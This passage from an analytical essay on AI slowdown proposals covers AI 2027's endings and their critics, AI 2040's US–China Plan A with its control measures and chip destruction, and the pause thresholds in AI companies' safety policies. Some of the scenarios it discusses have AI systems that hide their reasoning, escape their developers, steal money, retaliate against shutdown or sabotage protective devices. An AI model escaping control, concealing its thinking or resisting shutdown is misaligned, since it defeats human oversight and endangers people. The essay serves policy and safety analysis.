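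Kokotajlo and colleagues do not think this arrangement can last. Once the public understands how much power the committee has, its members will have to give up that power or use the AIs to end democracy. Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible. The members might split and let Congress take over, or the most ambitious might remove the others. The paper's writers expect the committee to have effectively settled the matter internally by the end of 2028. Even if the slowdown solves alignment, about 10 to 20 people might rule the world.

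### What had to go right

The good ending depends on at least six things.

- Someone catches Agent-4. Kokotajlo and colleagues think it very plausible that nobody would.
- The committee votes to slow down. If one member of the majority had switched sides, the vote would have been a tie.
- A model that reasons in readable English is still good enough to speed up research 20 times.
- The heads of the rival American companies give up their projects without going to court.
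- China neither overtakes OpenBrain nor starts a war while OpenBrain is slowing down.
- Researchers find a training method that works in about two months.

If each of these six steps has an 80% chance, given that the ones before it have happened, the chance of all six is only about 26%. A scenario can therefore be unlikely as a whole even if every step seems likely. The 80% figure is made up for illustration, and the world could also reach a good outcome by another route.

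The *AI 2027* team wrote the race ending first, because it seemed the most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They didn't mean the resulting slowdown ending as a recommendation, though they think slowing down is better than racing. They call its assumptions about alignment optimistic and describe it as muddling through with a lot of luck. They also say that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like it, and ask both companies to publish their own scenarios. The team made its own recommendation later, in *AI 2040*.

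### Criticism of the slowdown ending

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sharply criticizes the scenario's slowdown ending. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, but the essay gives one researcher's opinion, not the institute's. The researcher largely agrees with the race ending but finds "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown.

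One objection is that Agent-4 would know from *AI 2027* itself that a committee might shut it down, so it would copy itself out of OpenBrain's data centres beforehand and prepare to retaliate. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered an escape and judged it unlikely, because the AI would lose more from being noticed than it would gain by escaping. They admit that they could be wrong, and if they are, an October vote to slow down would come too late.

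The MIRI essay also doubts that political leaders would understand the danger. They are used to managing people, so they would probably ask for better oversight of Agent-4 instead of the different kind of AI they need. If one company slowed down, a rival would quickly overtake it, because the leading companies are much closer together than in the story. If the United States and China both paused, developers who wanted to continue would take their models to other countries. The author thinks that only a worldwide moratorium is likely to work, and that even this would be extremely hard.

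The most important objection for alignment research is that Safer-2 may have learned to hide what it is thinking. OpenBrain's researchers do not directly train models to have innocent-looking thoughts, but they reject training methods that produce bad thoughts and keep those that produce good ones, which could have the same effect if they do it often enough. The risk is greater if they keep trying methods until the warning signs stop, without understanding why each one failed. With only two months and a rival catching up, they would be under pressure to do that.

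A LessWrong post, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, questions whether a model that reasons in readable text can be good enough at research. When it appeared, the longest time horizon METR had measured was 2 hours and 17 minutes, for OpenAI's GPT-5. The post predicted that progress would slow and that text-based models would run out of training data before they could match the best programmers. The first AI to match them would therefore think in a form that people cannot read, and OpenBrain would have to invent a new kind of readable model during the slowdown. Time horizons have since reached about a work week, so the forecast of slower progress was wrong. But the most capable models may still stop reasoning in readable text, in which case the plan would fail at its first step.

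Other critics think the race ending is too gloomy. If they are right, the slowdown is less valuable. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, finds it implausible that people would be so defenceless against biological weapons in 2030. He argues that a world that could cure ageing could also make wearable devices that protect people from new infections. This is a good point if people have AIs and factories they can trust, but in the race ending the misaligned AIs run the factories and advise the governments, so they could sabotage the devices.

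### What a scenario can show

Writing a story this detailed forces its authors to make the dates and resources fit together. It brings out problems that are easy to miss in a general plan, such as how a company with a two-month lead can stay ahead during a three-month slowdown. Critics can also point to the exact step they do not believe.

AI 2027 is not evidence that Safer-2's training would work, because its authors chose that outcome. They also chose how the committee votes, so the story does not show how likely either ending is. The dates are uncertain too, since the authors thought the progress they describe for 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower. The timing has held up well so far. The story has a superhuman AI researcher in September 2027, and in late 2026 Lifland and colleagues still expected one in 2027. But an accurate arrival date would not make it more likely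 that researchers could align such an AI in two months.

### Two other sets of scenarios

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios with two endings each, so that governments can test their policies against very different futures rather than just one. AI progress stalls in one scenario, and a few companies come to dominate in another. The other three are about diplomacy, an arms race, and AI that rapidly improves itself.

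The online version of the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* puts the pause in its diplomacy scenario. In late 2027 an AI agent escapes from its developer and steals about $140,000, which frightens the public and brings governments together. In February 2029 a safety-minded company asks the United States and China to ban all models above a certain level of capability, including those that companies use only internally. The two presidents do not trust each other enough to agree to this, so they forbid companies to release more capable models to the public but let them keep building them in private.

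A ban like this does not lengthen the interval, because companies keep automating their research. In the ending "Unstable pause", it even slows safety work, because outside researchers cannot study the newest models, which have also stopped reasoning in readable text. In mid-2031 the United States allows a limited use of its best research AI, and China does the same within days. In the happier ending, "Licensed utopia", researchers learn to detect deception and then use older, aligned models to check newer ones, much as OpenBrain does. That takes until 2030, two years longer than in *AI 2027*. Governments then agree on a capability ceiling, which they review every year and can raise by a large majority.

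In the arms race scenario, China proposes a pause on military AI in July 2028, but the United States refuses because it cannot check whether China is complying. A month later, China invades Taiwan in one ending and blockades it in the other. The blockade leads to a nuclear standoff, and both countries then agree to pause some of their military AI programmes, though neither can be sure the other is complying.

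MIRI's governance researchers described four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025). In one, governments mostly leave AI companies alone. In another, the United States runs a national project to build superintelligence before anyone else. In a third, countries hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. The researchers prefer the fourth, in which governments build the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere, and then use them. MIRI later drafted an international agreement for such a halt.

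In AI 2027, OpenBrain's committee has to improvise its slowdown within weeks, when Agent-4 already runs much of the company. A prepared halt could begin before a model like Agent-4 exists. It could also last for years, because it would not depend on one company's lead over its rivals.

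## A US–China ceiling on AI at the level of top experts

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed description so far of a slowdown that governments prepare in advance and run together. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as a sequel to *AI 2027*, and Larsen, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo are among its six authors. In the story, superintelligence is on course to arrive in 2030, but the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays it until 2040.

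The AI Futures Project recommends the plan in its scenario but does not expect governments to follow it. The scenario describes roughly what the project thinks would happen if they did. *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while all other countries follow their own interests and try to thwart the US when that benefits them. The story therefore tests whether the plan could work if the United States wanted it to. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to this sequel, but is not one of its listed authors.

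### From the deal to the handoff

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China make the deal and halt the training of stronger models |
| January 2030 | Training resumes under a capability ceiling |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise the ceiling together |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at AI that matches or beats top experts, and put it to work on alignment |
| Around 2040 | People hand some powers of government to aligned AI, and superintelligence follows |

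Under the deal, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down nearly all the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. Training resumes once the participating countries are confident that nobody can steal the models' weights. Larsen (2026) writes in *Plan A*, a follow-up post on open research questions, that the January date is not essential, because the countries could stay paused for longer. But they have to agree eventually on whether the weights can be stolen.

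From then on, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training and selling models, but no model may exceed the ceiling. The US and China raise it at the same time and by the same amount. Each government regulates its own companies, without a world regulator, and the other governments can check what it is doing. Other countries follow the same rules in return for access to the AI and a share of the wealth it creates.

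Most of the progress in these years comes from adding chips, while governments hold back new algorithms. A reply in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* explains that this is because algorithms, unlike computing power, can spread to a covert project.

The pause comes in the mid-2030s, when AI systems outperform top human experts. These systems may be misaligned, so the plan relies on control measures meant to prevent harm even if they are. The data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards search visitors for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything the models do and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers also deliberately create some misaligned models, under very tight restrictions, to see what they try to do. Because developers are no longer racing,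 they can keep using models that reason in readable text.

In Alexander's scenario, these systems first help make AI trustworthy enough to do honest alignment research. Tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment work follow. In the best case, this produces a new kind of AI whose alignment people can prove mathematically. Meanwhile, people debate what values the aligned systems should have and how far they should obey governments.

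The dates leave about five years for all this, although Alexander writes of ten. Even five years is 12 times as long as the five-month pause in the earlier example of Plan C, so the same safety team, with the same help from AI, would do 13 to 79 years of work instead of 13 to 79 months. Plan A would also put far more AI labour on the problem than one company could.

At the handoff, people give aligned AI what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. In the story, superintelligence follows soon afterwards, which Alexander says is only for narrative flow. If the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure superintelligence was safe, Alexander would give them that time. If nobody has solved alignment by 2040, the plan allows the pause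 to continue indefinitely.

### The four principles

In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo reduces the plan to four principles.

1. Buy time. Governments forbid the rapid progress that would come from automated AI research. AI still improves every year, but at a pace closer to the one people are used to.
2. Publish research. Companies disclose how they train their models, including the designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Customers' conversations stay private. Safety researchers can build on each other's work, outsiders can spot dangerous practices, and the public can see exactly what values a company is giving its AI.
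3. Spread AI widely. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no small group controls the only advanced AI. Kokotajlo expects the first two principles to bring this about without much further effort, since nobody can race ahead or keep a method secret.
4. Keep progress reversible. If the deal breaks down, the world should return to roughly where it was when the deal began.

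Plan C nearly reverses the second and third principles. It has a company guard its secrets to protect the lead that gives it time for safety work. Under Plan A, a lead isn't needed for this because the agreement provides the time.

### Why a failed deal means destroying data centres

Reversibility is meant to solve a problem that the other principles create. Suppose the two countries stop just short of runaway AI research in 2029, keep building data centres for several years, and then fall out. The race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power, so it would go much faster than the one they had avoided.

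Larsen gives the AI Futures Project's best guess that a tenfold cut in computing power for research would make the runaway phase take 6 times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for increases in computing power, a process that would have taken a year in 2029 would take roughly two months with 10 times the computing power and ten days with 100 times.

If the deal collapses, the plan requires countries to destroy the data centres built after it was made. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. The new data centres would be built in places that are easy to bomb. A country that broke the deal would lose most of the chips it hoped to race with, which should discourage countries from breaking it.

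In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson finds the plan risky and compares it to halting a fire at the city gates, then filling the city with wooden towers from which to study it. In the scenario, computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The number of companies and countries with enough to start runaway AI development also rises.

Destroying chips would not remove the second danger that Davidson raises in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Under Plan A, companies may study new algorithms but must publish them, and the participating countries then decide which are too dangerous to use. By the mid-2030s there could be a long public list of forbidden methods. A country that kept some of its chips could adopt all these methods almost at once, so the world would not really have returned to its 2029 state.

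The threat may also become harder to carry out over time. By the mid-2030s, AI does most of the work in the economy and provides most people's incomes, so bombing the data centres would be an economic disaster for everyone, including the country that kept to the deal. That risk is a strong reason not to break the deal openly, but a government might bet that its rival would let a small violation pass.

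### Why not go slower

Alexander gives four reasons for finishing the pause within a decade or two, though a 50-year pause might seem better if more time makes AI safer.

The main problem is that agreements weaken over time. START and New START limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the arrangement broke down over the war in Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If an AI agreement collapsed before anyone had solved alignment, the US and China would start racing again.

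Simple arithmetic shows how quickly a small yearly risk adds up. The yearly figures here are only for illustration.

| Chance of collapse each year | Deal survives 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% |

Waiting another year makes sense if it reduces the risk of going ahead by more than the deal's possible collapse adds. By Lifland's estimates, misaligned takeover is 47 percentage points more likely in a race than under Plan A. If the deal has a 5% chance of collapsing in the next year, waiting adds about 2.4 points of risk (5% of 47), and alignment research during that year would have to reduce the risk by more than that. This is probably easy at the start of the pause, when there is a lot to learn, and gets harder as researchers run out of useful things to do. The added risk would be higher if a late race were more dangerous than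 an early one, as Davidson fears.

Alexander's second reason is that some country may have a covert project. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach a runaway. A much longer pause would let the covert project reach a runaway first.

The third is that chips and algorithms keep improving. A model that needs a city-sized data centre today might one day need only the equipment of a university laboratory. Inspectors could then no longer be sure of finding every dangerous project, and stopping these improvements completely might require authoritarian controls or slowing economic progress in general.

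Alexander adds a fourth reason that the scenario's main text leaves out. Advanced AI could help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics, so delaying it leaves people exposed to those dangers for longer. Alexander thinks that if this were the only consideration, a delay of decades would be justified, but not one of centuries.

All four are reasons for some kind of limit, but none is a reason for 2040 in particular. Alexander says the AI Futures Project would recommend a slower or faster pace if conditions in the 2030s called for it.

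### An economy that doubles every year

Plan A slows AI, but people living through it would still see faster change than at any time in history. AI systems and robots do a growing share of the work, and their numbers double once or twice a year. The economy grows by about 85% from 2032 to 2033. Countries then cap growth at one doubling a year by limiting computing power and trading permits to use it.

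The cap is meant to prevent another arms race. Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be 9 times what it was at the start, and the United States could easily crush China.

By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Permit revenue pays for a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander adjusts these amounts for extreme deflation, since AI makes most goods very cheap, but they are still hard to interpret because the dividend grows 64-fold in two years, while an economy that doubles every year would only quadruple. Kokotajlo is more confident that people would have what they need than about how they would cope. He expects today's political factions to disappear and new ideologies, many of them thought up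 by AI, to replace old ones.

Larsen acknowledges that mainstream economists instead expect growth to continue at around 3% a year. If they are right, Plan A would offer much smaller rewards for cooperating. Governments would also find a long pause harder to justify, because the scenario relies on new wealth to make up for lost jobs.

### The odds

The AI Futures Project estimates a 5–20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. Kokotajlo estimates that even if it does, there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, and he compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these estimates imply about a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe.

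Kokotajlo's 15% is lower than some colleagues' estimates for misaligned takeover alone, which are 19% for Greenblatt and 28% for Lifland. All three think the alternatives are worse.

The scenario's schedule is already a problem. Its deal begins a year before AI can fully automate coding, and one of the authors writes in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A* that starting later would make covert projects much more worrying. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, automated coding should come sooner, so the deal would have to begin by the end of 2026 to keep to the plan. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take another one to two years to prepare.

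### The assumption of wise leaders

Many critics doubt that an American government would choose this plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot assume the political change the policy needs. The United States and China may both fear losing control of AI, but they would disagree about who keeps the technological lead and who sets the ceiling. Friedman argues that the plan makes the deal attractive to China by offering concessions that Washington would never accept.

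A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests that a worried government might take over AI companies because that would be simpler than a treaty. Most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, and taking over unpopular companies would be easier to explain to voters than a treaty that helps foreign companies catch up. The reader points out that the scenario does not consider such a takeover, for which the US could use the Defense Production Act, as it does in *AI 2027*.

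Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even more unlikely. This is a fair defence of including an unlikely event in the story, but it does not answer Friedman's objection, because the whole plan depends on this particular event. The scenario gives good reasons to think that a willing US government could run a slowdown, but it offers much less help in making the government willing.

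Critics in the discussion under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* object to Plan A's surveillance and its ban on releasing model weights to the public. One defender replies that the plan would still work without the ban and with much more private use of AI, but concedes that the two governments could adopt Plan A and later switch to a more authoritarian version.

### Whether governments can hold back algorithms

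The ceiling also depends on slowing the discovery of better algorithms, which are much harder to control than chips. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario expects researchers to find a method so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. Under Plan A, the researchers would have to publish it. The commenter proposes restricting AI research the way governments restrict nuclear secrets, with Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories.

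If the two governments kept such a method secret, each could use it in a small project without the other noticing. The AI Futures Project also thinks that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is. Another commenter thinks that discovering such a method is unlikely, because about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power.

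Publication is also supposed to slow research, since companies have less reason to fund discoveries they must share. But a company may still profit from being first, and many researchers like to publish. According to one comment, Romeo Dean, another of the scenario's authors, has accepted that most of the slowdown must come from regulation.

A different commenter imagines how that regulation might fail. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on making its AI more pleasant to use, and academics begin to suspect that the method also made the AI smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, who are busy with complaints about biased models and a floating data centre that harms fish. By the time it raises this with India, European and American companies have copied the method. Weeks later, tests suggest the method makes models more likely to scheme, and the President has to persuade other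 leaders to give up something everyone already uses. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

The pause itself makes this harder. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argues that millions of AI systems at the level of top experts would produce superintelligence within a few years. Plan A would forbid them from working on stronger AI, and monitors could block obvious attempts. But alignment research involves studying how models learn, and some of its findings would also help people build more capable models.

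### Restricting chips or waiting for decades

These problems have led to proposals that focus less on algorithms. Larsen accepts that limiting computing power would reduce Davidson's "dry tinder" and would be easier to enforce than the published version of Plan A. The main variants differ in what they restrict.

| Plan | What governments restrict | Time it might buy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
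| Plan A | Capabilities, mostly by limiting algorithms | About a decade | A breakdown leaves far more chips to race with |
| Plan A* | The supply of chips | 15–30 years | Better algorithms can spread to covert projects |
| Dismantling the chip industry | Chips and the means to make them | The life of the deal plus 10–20 years | A hidden stock of chips becomes more valuable |
| Plan S | All work on more capable AI | A few years to many decades | The deal may collapse before anyone is ready |

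Plan A* comes from a commenter who had helped with the scenario. It keeps most of Plan A but lets algorithms improve while governments tightly limit the number of chips.

Another commenter proposes that the two countries destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the deal failed, rebuilding the industry would take 10–20 years, which would leave time to negotiate another deal. This would solve the problem of reversibility much more thoroughly than a promise to bomb data centres later.

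One of the authors replies that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worries about covert projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would give a country little advantage in Plan A, where everyone else has far more. In a world that had given up advanced chips, the same stock might be enough to build superintelligence while other countries were still negotiating. The commenter answers that chips mostly wear out after about five years and that spies would probably find the project. A hidden AI would also lack the huge population of robots that it could take over in Plan A.

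The AI Futures Project's Plan S is an indefinite halt. The halt could end once researchers make enough progress on alignment, or once people have reliable lie detectors, copies of human brains running on computers, or ways to make people more intelligent. *AI 2040* includes Plan S as a serious option, and one of its authors says it "might even be better than Plan A". MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would also postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades".

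Supporters of a long halt disagree with the AI Futures Project about what people would do with the time. One commenter thinks alignment is so difficult that people should raise human intelligence before tackling it. An author replies that raising the intelligence of a whole population would take at least 40 years even if everything went quickly, and that smarter people might also race to build superintelligence. The case for Plan S depends on how long a halt can last. If an agreement could hold for a century, people could wait for better institutions and better science. But a halt that makes little use of advanced AI could end with alignment still unsolved if the agreement is likely to fail within 20 years.

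The United States could also start the pause without China. Larsen lists a "domestic-first" version, in which the United States regulates its own companies enough to make AI takeover unlikely and seeks an international deal only if other countries do not follow. Kokotajlo now prefers to start this way. Chinese developers rely heavily on American advances, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. One early step would be to require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development.

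## Pauses triggered by automated AI research

Plan A needs a deal before anyone knows how much automated AI research will speed up progress. A conditional commitment leaves the date of the slowdown open. Developers carry on for now but promise to slow down when a stated trigger occurs, such as AI becoming able to do most of their research.

People who disagree about when AI research will be automated can still agree to pause when it is. Those who think it is decades away give up little by committing, while those who expect it next year get a slowdown when it matters. Committing early should also make it harder for companies to find excuses not to pause, because a company that first discusses a pause once its models can do research will have a strong financial incentive to decide against it.

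### What a workable trigger needs

A trigger has five parts:

1. a quantity that someone can measure,
2. a threshold for that quantity,
3. someone to judge whether AI has crossed it,
4. a response that then becomes compulsory,
5. a condition for going back to normal.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic similarly write in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

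The hardest part is choosing which quantity should trigger a pause. Computing power is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Tests of research ability track the danger more closely, but models soon get nearly everything right, and the tests can then no longer measure progress. The pace of AI progress is closest to what people fear, but nobody can measure a speedup until some of the extra progress has already happened.

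### The 2023 letter and the conditional treaty

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The proposed pause was defined by dates and had no trigger, which avoids most of the measurement problem. But the start date was unrelated to whether AI could help with alignment research, and six months might end before researchers had learned anything useful.

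*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty. Once a developer used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model, auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

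Combining a simple count with expert judgment is sensible, but both have problems. Scholefield and colleagues review earlier proposals that set the computing threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold range. Any fixed threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ next year. If automated research triples the rate of improvement, efficiency rises 27-fold in a year and the model takes about 4 × 10²³. The threshold would therefore go out of date fastest when AI research is being automated, which is what it is meant to detect. Some researchers want to revise it every couple of months.

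The inspectors would also have trouble, because nobody yet knows how to make tests that are both reliable and complete. The UK's AI safety institute has written that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti would first identify the evidence that would persuade policymakers to pause, then design tests that could produce it. Others would require developers to show that a model is safe before continuing.

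### The companies' thresholds

Leading AI companies have their own thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's is the most detailed. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, either of two findings is enough:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.
- AI progress is going at least twice as fast as it otherwise would, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

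Doubling the pace of AI progress means fitting two years of progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power for training triples in a normal year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together have the same effect as 9 times the computing power. At double the pace, the gain in a year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic has repeatedly reworded its threshold for AI speeding up AI progress. The February version was unclear about whether it meant doubling the pace of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, so in April the company specified the first. The April version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), compared the pace of progress only with what it would have been without AI's help. If easy discoveries were running out and progress without AI would have fallen to half its old pace, AI that kept progress steady would count as having doubled the pace.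 In July Anthropic added that progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, so steady progress no longer counts. This fits the company's aim of detecting the start of runaway progress, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. Models reach the lower one, "High", when they help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. They reach "Critical" when they amount to a superhuman research scientist, or when OpenAI achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. At Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. The speed test would trigger this pause late, because three months at five times the 2024 pace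 brings 15 months' worth of progress before anyone has to stop.

Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also has two levels. At the first, AI has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates, though the framework gives no figure for "substantially". At the second, AI can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The main responses are tighter security and a safety review before wide use, not a pause.

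| Proposal | What sets it off | Who judges | Required response | When work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 open letter | Nothing; starts at once | Nobody needs to | Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Conditional treaty | A set amount of computing power, then a bad audit | Network of government institutes | Pause | When the institutes accept the risk |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI can replace all researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | Chief executive and one other officer | Safety measures; delay only in some cases | When the safety case is strong, or the lead is gone |
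| OpenAI, April 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher, or five times the 2024 pace | Company leadership | Halt | When OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI can replace any AI research team, or progress is "substantially" faster | Company's own governance bodies | Security and safety review | No pause to end |

All three companies judge themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide. They need approval from the board and a separate oversight trust only if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would create much of the risk anyway. If a model crosses the threshold and Anthropic withholds important parts of its risk report from the public, at least one outside reviewer must see the full version and comment publicly, but reviewers can't block the company's decisions.

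### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic made a much firmer promise in the first version of its policy, published in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment, regardless of what its rivals did, if its models were about to reach the next level of danger and it could not put adequate safeguards in place first.

By early 2026, AI was getting close to triggering one of the old thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February, in its running notes on the policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new policy drops the entry-level threshold and sets a new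 one at AI that can replace the entire research staff or double the pace of progress.

The unconditional promise went too. Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now promises to delay development in two situations, both of which require a model past the new threshold:

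- Anthropic is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it still has a significant lead.
- All competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic will delay until its safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

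The first is a written promise to use the lead to slow down, much as in Plan C. But neither promise applies if Anthropic is a month ahead of a careless rival, because Anthropic then has no significant lead and the rival has no strong safety measures. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its leaders at the time. A company loses the most by slowing down alone when it is in a close race with a careless rival, and that is also when the public most needs to know in advance what the company will do.

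The old promise was weaker than it looked, however. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on the rewrite, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A company is not really bound by a trigger it can rewrite. A law or treaty would be harder to change.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he now expects any leading company to change its threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below it. He thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release, but advance commitments were supposed to reduce the need to trust the companies' judgment. He thinks companies should need much stronger evidence to relax their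 rules, especially when a model is about to break them, and should accept some real disadvantages to keep their word.

### Why output is not research speed

Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that a typical engineer there added about 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024. They also report that when Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median answer was that they produced about 4 times as much with the Claude model Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI.

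None of these figures measures the research speedup. The first is the share of code that Claude wrote, which would be the same if engineers could have written that code almost as quickly themselves, or if much of it were unimportant. The second measures quantity, and Favaro and Clark call it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

Even if engineers really did write code 8 times faster, research would not go 8 times faster, because coding is only part of the work. Favaro and Clark point to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing for how much a whole process gains when only one part of it speeds up:

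overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share that stays slow + share that speeds up ÷ its speedup).

If coding takes up half of the work, an 8-fold speedup in coding makes the whole 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 8), or about 1.8, times faster. If coding takes up 80%, the overall speedup is about 3.3 times. Anthropic has already run into this limit on overall speed, since Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

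The survey figure is closer to what people want to know, but it depends on staff imagining how they would work without AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true gain to be somewhat lower and cite METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The figure also measures only the gain in labour, and under Cotra's square-root formula, 4 times the labour makes algorithms improve only twice as fast.

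Anthropic's threshold is one step further away, because it measures AI progress as a whole. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms contribute equally to progress. If AI speeds up only the algorithms,

pace of AI progress = (1 + √labour gain) ÷ 2.

| Estimated gain in labour | How much faster algorithms improve | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 4× (staff survey, March 2026) | 2× | 1.5× |
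| 9× | 3× | 2× (the threshold) |
| 10× (Cotra's later guess) | 3.2× | 2.1× |
| 12× (staff's later informal estimate) | 3.5× | 2.2× |

So staff could be right that they get four times as much done, and Anthropic could still be well short of its threshold. The two later estimates put it slightly over, but all of these inputs are rough, and an error of a quarter in the labour gain is enough to change the answer for the last two rows.

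The essay also reports results on even narrower tasks. When Anthropic asked its models to speed up code that trains a small AI model, the average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. But the task has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and Favaro and Clark warn against reading the result as a speedup in real training.

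Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and had a Claude model judge whether the researcher's next step or a model's suggestion was better. Mythos Preview's suggestion was rated better 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were rated better only about 20% of the time. Claude is a useful second opinion when researchers make mistakes, but on this evidence it could not yet replace good researchers' judgment.

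### How close the threshold is

In August 2026 Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. AI had made its research significantly faster, but the company did not believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It was less sure than before, explaining that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

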